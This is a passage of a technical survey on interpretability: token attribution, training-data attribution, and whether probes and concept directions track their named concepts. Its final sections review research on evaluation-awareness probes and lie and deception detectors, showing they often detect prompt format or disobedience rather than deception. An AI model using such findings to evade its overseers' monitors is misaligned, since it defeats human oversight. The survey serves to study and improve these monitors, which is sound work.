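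Liu and colleagues also set the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. A more negative score means a larger fall, which is better. LAMBADA consists of stories whose last word requires the wider context to predict. The translation data is German to English.

| Method | Uses the target | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
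|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | Yes | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | No | −1.17 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | No | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

In 10 of 12 comparisons across six models and both datasets, one of the two methods without a target token significantly beat the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input. Many of the margins were small, and Liu and colleagues chose the best method for each comparison from the same results. Still, the test measures the probability of one particular token, and methods that don't use that token did as well as or better than those that do.

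Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely tokens depend on. This is plausible when the correct token is already likely, but it gives little information about unlikely candidates, which are often what someone investigating a model cares about. Evidently, a method can do very well on a standard faithfulness test even if its attributions don't depend at all on the token being explained.

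Some methods mix the two approaches. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) add a measure of curvature to a measure of how much masking a token changes the output distribution, then multiply the sum by a score based on attention. They describe the result as conditioned on the target, but only the curvature term changes when the target at the same position changes from "barking" to "crying". They also criticize another method because its scores depend heavily on which target and alternative the user picks, but that is a flaw only if the correct scores don't also depend on those choices.

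### Declaring the question

Even with a fixed target token, attribution can be used to answer several different questions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores have no definite meaning until the user declares five things: the score being explained, what stays fixed, the output being explained, how the model generates it, and which tokens can receive credit. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes part of this in its definition of an attribution method, which takes the model, the input, a list of sources and the generated text.

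Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which the model wrote itself. Restricting credit to the prompt moves it to "black". Someone who saw the first attribution might wrongly conclude that the English sentence hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

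To measure how much these choices matter, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to tokens that only mark the chat format. Restricting attribution to the prompt also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63.

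Changing the score while keeping the same target token had a similar effect:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

At any single input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so the two give the same ranking. Their rankings differ in the last row because integrated gradients averages over many inputs, and using the probability gives more weight to inputs where it is higher.

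Numerical error may explain some of the disagreement. Integrated gradients scores should add up to the difference between the logits for the real and blank inputs. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and that selection can switch abruptly along the path between the two inputs. In a separate check on 60 questions, the median error in the sum was still 47% after 200 steps. The rankings nevertheless beat random ones on 91% of targets in a deletion test. The exact correlations are therefore uncertain, but two people explaining the same token with the same method can still get different answers because they asked different questions.

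### Long reasoning outputs

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and a separate attribution for each would be too much to read. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers have recently adapted token attribution to longer outputs.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, explain a whole stored response at once. They run the model on the original prompt, then again with chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text token, and divide the difference in the same response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. Ordinary backpropagation uses each operation's slope at one point, but DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the operation's values in the two runs. The scores therefore add up exactly to the measured difference, with positive scores for tokens that support the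 response and negative scores for tokens that oppose it.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best score on one deletion measure in 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.232 (lower is better), and the next best method scored 0.349. Two of the three tasks it lost by a clear margin required the model to look up four or eight different keys in one response.

The target is now the response, or any part of it that the user selects. A longer target makes the question vaguer, because a prompt token that supports one step and opposes another can score near zero. Many of the response's tokens also concern grammar and format, and their share of the total would be similar for a different answer. A user who wants to ask about the answer itself has to select the tokens that state it.

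### Position and attention sinks

If c(i) is much longer for one input token than for the rest, that token will tend to have a large score for every target. This could happen because of the token's position rather than its meaning.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for position preferences by training BERT and ModernBERT classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. They recorded which position got the highest attribution score. Their measure is 0 if every position gets the highest score equally often, and at most 1. In BERT, it was 0.39 to 0.53 for the plain gradient and 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. In ModernBERT, the ranges were 0.05 to 0.66 and 0.04 to 0.16. Two common faithfulness measures were near zero for every method, so they didn't detect the difference.

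At least some of the preference for position must come from the attribution methods, because they gave conflicting results for the same classifiers. Some could also come from the classifiers, since a classifier could depend on position even when position is useless, and a faithful method should then report it. These classifiers were small, and the result may not carry over to models that generate text.

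This effect is stronger in generative models, because attention sinks occur in text as well as in images. Attention weights add up to 1, so a model must assign all of its attention even when the other tokens contain nothing useful. It often assigns it to the first token or a punctuation mark. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that gets a lot of attention but carries little information. Sinks may be useful, since *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that they make the model less sensitive to small changes in other tokens.

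*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in NLLB-200, a translation model, the end-of-sentence token receives about 83% of the attention paid to the source text, and the words themselves about 12%. If two output words each had 83% of their attention on that token and the remaining 17% on completely different words, their attention maps would still have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Comparisons of attention maps should therefore exclude sink tokens like this one.

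Sinks also affect methods that do use the target. Liu and colleagues examined integrated gradients on their "liberal" example and found large gradients near the blank end of the path, concentrated on the earliest tokens. These gradients dominated the average and obscured "Columbia". Nguyen used the same kind of baseline and says a sink at the start of the text caused much of the 36% that went to formatting tokens. In both cases, much of the score comes from inputs that contain almost no text.

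### Comparing candidates directly

The obvious measurement is to compute plain attributions for several candidate next tokens after the same prompt and report how similar they are. Yin and Neubig, Liu and colleagues, and Nguyen don't report this, and it may not exist for current language models. Li and colleagues come close by comparing caption words, but their comparison covers only the image tokens of models that describe pictures.

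A study of this question would need to compare several kinds of candidate token. For example, "barking" and "crying" should depend on the word "from" in the prompt in the same way, but "barking" and "bark" should not. The study would also need to compare attributions for logits with attributions for log-probabilities, because logit attributions could be very similar due to a term added equally to every logit, which doesn't affect any probability.

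It would take little compute. With gradient times input, each additional candidate needs one more backward pass, which took Liu and colleagues 0.027 seconds on a short translation prompt with a single workstation GPU. At that speed, twenty candidates would take about half a second.

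## Why can training-data attribution name the same examples for every query?

Most current methods of training-data attribution score a training example by multiplying its gradient by the gradient of the query, which is usually the model's loss on one test example. The training example's gradient is the same for every query, so an example with a very large gradient can rank first for many unrelated queries. Dividing by the length of the training example's gradient fixes this, but the same examples can still recur when queries share a template or an answer format.

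### A product of two gradients

Suppose someone removed training example i and retrained the model. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate how much the loss on a test example would rise, without the retraining:

influence(i, test) = g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i)

Here g(test) and g(i) are the gradients of the loss on the two examples with respect to the model's weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less emphasis to directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights in those directions would raise the loss on the rest of the training data more.

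The query appears only in g(test). *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that g(i) is the same for every query, so one can compute it once and store it. As in Grad-CAM, the query only reweights a fixed set of vectors.

Take two queries with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), three training examples, and an H that changes nothing:

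| Training gradient | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (0, 1) | Cosine with (1, 0) | Cosine with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The third example ranks first for both queries under the dot product and for neither under cosine similarity. In general, under the dot product, an example whose gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the query ranks above a perfect match if its gradient is more than ten times as long as the match's. The third example can't rank first for every query, because for (−1, 0) it scores −5 and comes last, although ranking by absolute value would put it first again.

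An example's gradient is long when the model fits the example badly. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient's length is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the example's label. If that probability is 0.01, perhaps because someone mislabelled the example, the gradient is 99 times as long as it would be for the same input at a probability of 0.99.

### Outliers that come first for everything

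In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this repetition on two small image classifiers. They found the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images and counted how many different examples that gave. They also recorded the average probability that the model assigned to those examples' labels.

| Score | MNIST, different examples | MNIST, probability | CIFAR-10, different examples | CIFAR-10, probability |
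|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 | 0.17 | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| Relative influence | 8,776 | 0.94 | 8,336 | 0.93 |

Relative influence, a proposed remedy, ranks training examples by how much each would change the test loss for a fixed amount of change to the whole model. One version divides the influence by the length of H⁻¹g(i), and the version in the table divides it by the square root of the example's influence on itself. Both amount to a kind of cosine similarity.

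Another test used a network that predicts which language a surname comes from. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", the influence function returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Nasikan" and "Jugai". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Tzarakov" and other names ending in "kov".

For 100 MNIST images, Barshan and her co-authors then removed the top training example and retrained the classifier:

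| How they chose the example | Change in test loss | Change in weights | Change in loss across the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

So the outliers did matter. Normalizing reduced the effect on the test image by about a fifth, which is well within the error bars, and reduced the effect on everything else by about nine tenths. But the experiment used logistic regression, which satisfies the theory's assumptions much better than a deep network does.

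### Three tests and the measures that failed

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues proposed three tests that any such measure should pass. One is the weight-randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues. The identical class test requires the top training example to belong to the class the model predicted. For the identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a model on the merged labels, and required the top example to come from the same original class as the query. For example, if cats and frogs are both merged into class A, the top example for a cat should still be a cat.

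These are average pass rates over six datasets of images, text and tables:

| Measure | Weight randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher kernel | Passes | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Influence function | Passes | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Dot product of final activations | Fails | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Relative influence | Passes | 0.78 | 0.66 |
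| Cosine of final activations | Passes | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passes | 0.996 | 0.75 |

Influence functions, which use the same formula as the Fisher kernel but with a different curvature matrix, depend on the model's weights and still do badly on both class tests, so the weight test reveals little about whether a method's output depends on the query. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that random choice would pass the class test with probability 1/C, where C is the number of classes. A method that returned the same example for every query would score the same, because that example's class would match one query in C. Hanawa and colleagues found that the three unnormalized gradient measures almost always chose examples with extremely long vectors, although such examples were rare.

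The near-perfect score for the cosine of gradients is partly due to the labels, which help determine the gradients. In a linear classifier, the cosine includes a factor that is never negative for two examples of the same class but can be negative for different classes. That factor alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the score of 0.75 on that test is more informative. The class tests measure whether an explanation would convince a user, so a mislabelled frog that changed the model's prediction for a cat would fail them.

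### Long passages and shared templates

In language models, a long passage can have a large gradient simply because its gradient is a sum over many tokens. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model for the sources of 5,415 facts. They checked how often a passage supporting the fact appeared in the top ten results. They also trained the model for one step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose.

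| Method | Supporting passage in top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Dot product of gradients | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Cosine of gradients | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar (their method) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Without normalization, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages.

Even with cosine similarity, some passages kept coming up because they imitated a template that many queries shared, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Suppose two queries have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the first coordinate stands for the template. A training example with gradient (1, 0, 0), which has only the template, has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with both queries. An example with gradient (0, 1, 0), which has the fact behind the first query, scores only 0.10 for that query. Normalizing doesn't help because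 both training gradients already have length 1. But if we divide the first coordinate of every gradient by 100, the two examples swap scores for the first query.

TrackStar similarly estimates curvature partly from the queries' own gradients, so directions that all the queries share get less weight. In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, this raised the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten results from 40.6% to 49.6%.

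Gradient-based attribution can depend more on a question's answer format than on its content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven formats, including true/false, multiple choice and JSON, and compared the gradients in eight models. Gradients for different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a cosine similarity near 0.4, after a correction for noise in individual gradients. Gradients for the same benchmark in different kinds of format had a similarity near zero. Two unrelated multiple-choice questions may therefore retrieve many of the same training examples, while rewriting one of them as a true/false question may change its list completely.

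Some of the trouble comes from how gradients weight the tokens within each document. Under the usual loss, a token's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Other things being equal, a token with p = 0.5 counts fifty times as much as one with p = 0.99, so a well-learned fact contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. They added distractors that copied the wording of the queries but didn't contain the answers. In one such setting, the dot product of gradients recovered 1% of the right documents. Removing the factor 1 − p raised this to 35%, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

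### How often do the same documents come back?

There may be no published count of how often attribution names the same training examples for unrelated queries to a large language model. Chang and colleagues mention examples that recur across queries but don't say how often. Most other studies measure whether the right documents rank highly, and a low score on that measure can have many causes.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ranked 200 training examples by their influence on two sets of harmful prompts that differed in class balance. The two top-50 lists shared 40 examples (a Jaccard similarity of 0.667), compared with 12.5 expected by chance. This overlap is reassuring because the two sets are nearly the same query.

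Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, come closest to measuring how much the top documents overlap between prompts. They ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts and compared the rankings with BM25's. On OLMo2-1B, their top-100 lists shared 1% of documents with BM25's with plain gradients and 11% with curvature included. Chance would give 0.1%. We would expect the 1% either if plain gradients kept returning the same documents or if they returned different irrelevant ones each time. Comparing the lists for all 4,950 pairs of prompts would show which, and would need no new gradients if the scores were saved.

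### What the corrections cost

If the influence formula is right, normalizing should make its predictions of the effect of retraining less accurate. In the first example, removing (5, 5) would raise the loss on the first query five times as much as removing (1, 0), but cosine similarity ranks (1, 0) higher.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. They added up each method's scores to predict the result of each retraining, then measured the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results.

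| Method | How it works | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Approximates this from a few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function with approximate curvature | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Normalized and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Quirke and colleagues say TrackStar's compression could explain its result, so the effect of normalizing alone is unknown. Even if normalizing caused the whole drop from 0.257 to 0.184, the drop would be small compared with the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC.

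Other evidence suggests that corrections can help. In the one-step training test, passages chosen by normalized scores had far more effect on the answer. Chang and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and concluded that the corrections remove noise. But adding a passage at the end of training differs from leaving it out, and an optimizer that limits the size of its steps could cancel the advantage of a large gradient. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, uses the normalization by Barshan and her co-authors. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report that removing the highest-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

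Yu and colleagues tested their change to the loss by removing the top-ranked documents from an existing benchmark and retraining. With the largest removals, the change made accuracy fall by 40% instead of 8% for a method called TRAK. For EK-FAC, adding the top-ten-token rule made accuracy fall by 46% instead of 30%. These corrections therefore improved the choice of documents to remove.

As a side effect, normalizing can favour very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen fact or grammatical pattern, then tested whether they could find those sentences using normalized influence scores. In one setting, 22% of the top-ten results for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments contained a relevant name, but one like this could come up for almost any question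 about Buenos Aires.

They also used a contrastive score, which subtracts a sentence's influence on "The boy hurt herself" from its influence on "The boy hurt himself". In the template example, this kind of subtraction leaves (0, 1, −1), so the example with only the template scores zero. The contrast was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns, including this one. Even with the contrast, at most 30% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern in the model trained on the most text, though the share was higher in models trained on less text. BM25 with the same contrast reached 100%.

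TrackStar's curvature correction needs a batch of similar queries, which someone investigating a single output may not have. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, left out the correction when they traced open-ended text from a small model trained on Wikipedia. One training step on TrackStar's top ten passages changed the text's probability by 8.9%, compared with 8.8% for random passages. Leaving out the correction may not fully explain the weak result, since Chang and colleagues got good results on facts with ordinary curvature.

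Berdoz and colleagues work in reverse, training the model briefly towards and away from the generated text and measuring how the loss on each training passage differs between the two. For small steps, that difference is again a product of the same two gradients, so passages with large gradients still have an advantage.

### When an example matters for everything

A recurring example can be a correct attribution, as the MNIST outliers were, and someone looking for mislabelled data would want to see it. Text that teaches an answer format can also help with many questions. Chang and colleagues found that 62% of the passages TrackStar retrieved contained at least part of the answer's name. They suggest that such passages make the model more likely to give that answer in general.

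The direct way to check whether an example matters for every query is to remove it, retrain the model, and measure the loss on several unrelated queries. If it does matter, those losses should change by more than they do between two retrainings that differ only in random seed. Removing one passage out of millions will rarely have an effect that large, so with language models it is usually necessary to remove a group of passages.

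If the model isn't retrained to check, a large gradient is better evidence of an example's influence when training reached a minimum of the loss. There, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so many other examples balance an outlier's large gradient, and removing the outlier lets the weights move. But people rarely train neural networks to a minimum, as Sindlinger and colleagues note. If training stopped earlier, a large gradient may only mean that the model never learned the example.

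## Does a probe or a concept direction respond to the concept it is named after?

A probe or concept direction often responds only in part to the concept it is named after. Most detect something real in a model's activations, but that may be the format of the prompt, whether the model is obeying an instruction, or which copy of the model produced the activation. Researchers choose the name, and the training labels usually fit several other names equally well.

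### Where the labels enter

A linear probe takes an activation h and computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the examples labelled "yes" and close to 0 for the others. A difference-of-means direction is simpler. As *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) defines it, it is the average activation over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones. The dot product of this direction with a new activation gives a score, and researchers can also add the direction to activations to steer the model.

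The difference of means and the probe's weight vector w are both weighted sums of the same training activations. With n⁺ positive and n⁻ negative examples, the difference of means gives each positive example the weight 1/n⁺ and each negative example −1/n⁻. For the probe, each step of gradient descent adds every activation to w in proportion to its label minus its current predicted probability p. The labels are the query, and they affect only the weights on fixed activations, as the class affects only the weights on fixed feature maps in Grad-CAM. We can therefore test query sensitivity by changing the labels, keeping the model and texts the same, and checking whether the accuracy or the direction changes.

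### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared how well probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, learned parts of speech and a control task. For the control task, they randomly gave each distinct word one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "rental" might always count as an adverb. These tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

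| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Small neural network | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The small neural network was nearly as accurate on noise as on grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The table also shows higher accuracy but lower selectivity for the first layer, which complicates comparisons between layers. This may be because probes can identify individual words more easily in the first layer.

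*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that high accuracy on a control task with random labels need not mean that the probe is too powerful, because the activations contain the identity of the word, which is the information the task requires. The paper's own prompting-based probe got 74.48% on a control task and looked like the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

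A more serious limitation of random labels is that they can't expose a probe that detects a real property other than the one it is named after. If every "evaluation" prompt in the training data is a multiple-choice question, a probe that detects multiple choice will do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

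Some newer control tasks test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

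### Labels that go together

When two concepts usually occur together, the directions found for them are similar. Suppose activations have one coordinate for airplanes and one for sky, each equal to 1 if the photograph shows it and 0 if not. Of 100 photographs, 40 show both, 10 show only an airplane, 10 show only sky and 40 show neither. The difference-of-means direction for "airplane" is (1, 0.6), because sky appears in 80% of the airplane photographs and 20% of the rest. The direction for "sky" is (0.6, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.88, although the network represents the two concepts at right angles.

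*ConceptBasis* (2026) mentions the same confusion of airplanes with sky, and addresses it by regressing the activations on all the concept labels together. In the example, this gives exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the regression can only correct for concepts that someone has labelled. It also needs the 20 photographs that show one thing without the other, because without them the two sets of labels would be identical.

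In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B for a guessing game in which each copy hides one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", with four copies per word. They then trained probes to tell which word a copy was hiding, or whether the activation came from the original model. On unrelated prompts such as "What is 15 times 27?", the probes scored 99.7%, 99.2% and 98.3% at three layers, compared with 16.7% for chance. The probes were meant to show that activations still encode the hidden word even when an activation oracle fails to name it.

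However, each copy had only one word, and activations from the same copy appeared in both the training data and the test data. A probe could learn to recognize the 20 copies by the traces fine-tuning left in them, without detecting the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the accuracy may partly reflect "stable checkpoint-level signatures".

A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang would reassign the five words at random among the 20 copies and retrain the probes. If accuracy stayed near 98%, recognizing individual copies would be enough to explain the original result. Bersia and Gaintseva ran a different check, training a probe on copies from one version of the fine-tuning and testing it on copies from another. They report that the probes transferred across many conditions, which is good evidence that they do more than recognize individual copies. But this check left out the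 unrelated prompts. Copies with the same word also learned from overlapping data, so the probes could be detecting a trace of that data.

### Evaluation or exam format?

Several groups have built probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one in the usual way, with benchmark questions as the positive examples and ordinary user requests as the negative ones. She then separated the purpose of a prompt from its format. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe called "evaluation":

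| Prompts | Usual training | Training with format and purpose separated |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation prompts in casual form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe for evaluation awareness detects the format of the prompt. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the training prompts. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their format also had almost no effect. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had compared its probes with random probes and with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. Those baselines are sensible, but a probe can beat all of them by detecting whether a prompt is multiple choice.

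The repaired probe's scores are weaker evidence than they seem. It was trained and tested on the same four collections of prompts, so it may have learned to recognize the collections instead of the concept. For instance, all the casual evaluation prompts are opening lines from one set of dialogues.

A better test requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the model took it for an evaluation. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognizes an evaluation. They applied ten probes built on the original model to activations from before the sign appears. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Four directions built by contrasting prompts about evaluation with prompts about deployment had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

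One of those four directions scored 0.931 on one benchmark, BBH. That score is less impressive than it looks, because BBH prompts in this study begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

The probes may score low partly because they and the sign track different things, both called evaluation awareness. The sign mostly follows cues that a prompt is a test question, and hardly follows suspicion about the user's intentions.

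### Lying or disobeying?

Probes for lying have a similar problem, because models are trained to be honest and so a lie is usually also an act of disobedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reversed that relationship. It used questions like "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is true but disobedient, with "[11]", which is false but obedient.

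They also had models answer factual questions in character, for example as a flat-earther. In the ordinary version of this test, the true answers come from a normal assistant and the false ones from the character, so the system prompt gives the label away. In the harder version, both answers follow the character's prompt. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe always ranks the true answer as more honest:

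| What the probe learned from | Characters, ordinary | Characters, same prompt | Obedience reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

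An AUROC of 0.032 is highly informative. If we keep the scores but label the same answers by obedience instead of truth, the AUROC becomes 0.968. On this data, the probe presented as a lie detector is very good at detecting disobedience.

The last row shows the remedy that von Klinski and colleagues propose. As they note, its perfect score is unsurprising because its training data separated truth from obedience. The 0.976 score is more interesting because the training data had no characters in it. There must be other confounders, though, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two related ones almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

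A good overall score can hide this kind of failure. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on two Llama models, but the detector flagged only 9% and 2%, respectively, of the lies the models told without being instructed to deceive. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found false positives, with deception probes often flagging sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games and translations of someone else's lie.

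Broader training data seems to help. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on a large set of falsehoods detected more falsehoods than a language-model monitor at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Directions with a large part in common

Directions can also agree because researchers compared all of the concepts with the same baseline. Suppose someone builds directions for "triangle", "prime number" and "average" by subtracting the mean activation of the same non-mathematical texts. The first coordinate stands for mathematics in general, and each concept has one coordinate of its own:

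- triangle: (2, 1, 0, 0)
- prime number: (2, 0, 1, 0)
- average: (2, 0, 0, 1)

Every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8. The mean of the three is (2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and subtracting it from the triangle direction leaves (0, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Here are the scores of two texts before and after this subtraction, which is called centering:

| Text | Triangle | Prime number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
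| About triangles, original directions | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Other mathematics, original directions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| About triangles, centered directions | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Other mathematics, centered directions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before centering, any mathematical text, such as one about triangles, gets a high score on the direction for prime numbers. After centering, only the direction that matches the text's concept gives a positive score.

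In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built directions for 201 mathematical concepts and centered them because directions built against a single baseline share a large component.

Centering makes the average similarity low whatever the directions contain. Centered directions sum to zero, so if n of them have equal lengths, their average cosine similarity must be −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for the three in the example and −0.005 for 201. A low average after centering is therefore no evidence that each direction is specific to its concept.

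Whether to subtract the common part depends on what the researcher wants to compare triangles with. The original direction distinguishes triangles from ordinary text, so the mathematics belongs in it. Subtracting the common part gives a direction that distinguishes triangles from other mathematics, and this direction would change if the researcher added or removed concepts.

Gangloff also tested what the centered directions contain, using a graph that links mathematical structures to their special cases. The directions reflected how close two concepts are in the graph but not which one includes the other. Simple statistics of the words in the same texts reflected closeness at least as well, and once he removed what those statistics explain, the directions no longer reflected closeness at all. So a direction named after a concept may largely track the vocabulary of its topic. The model does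 represent more than this vocabulary, because a separate probe could predict whether a given object is an instance of a given structure.

Two directions can also be very similar because their concepts are closely related. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares 1,036 directions and finds that "warmth vs coldness" has a median cosine similarity of 0.163 with the others but 0.943 with "empathy vs indifference". To check whether such neighbours can be told apart, the study builds each direction twice, from separate halves of the stories. If they can, a direction should be more similar to its second version than to its nearest neighbour.

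Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this most directly for deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained probes for 16 kinds of deception on Gemma 2 9B, using the same factual statements and changing only the honest and dishonest instructions before them. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues think these probes share a direction for the intent to deceive. The direction could also reflect a more mundane difference between most honest and most dishonest instructions, which the obedience results make plausible.

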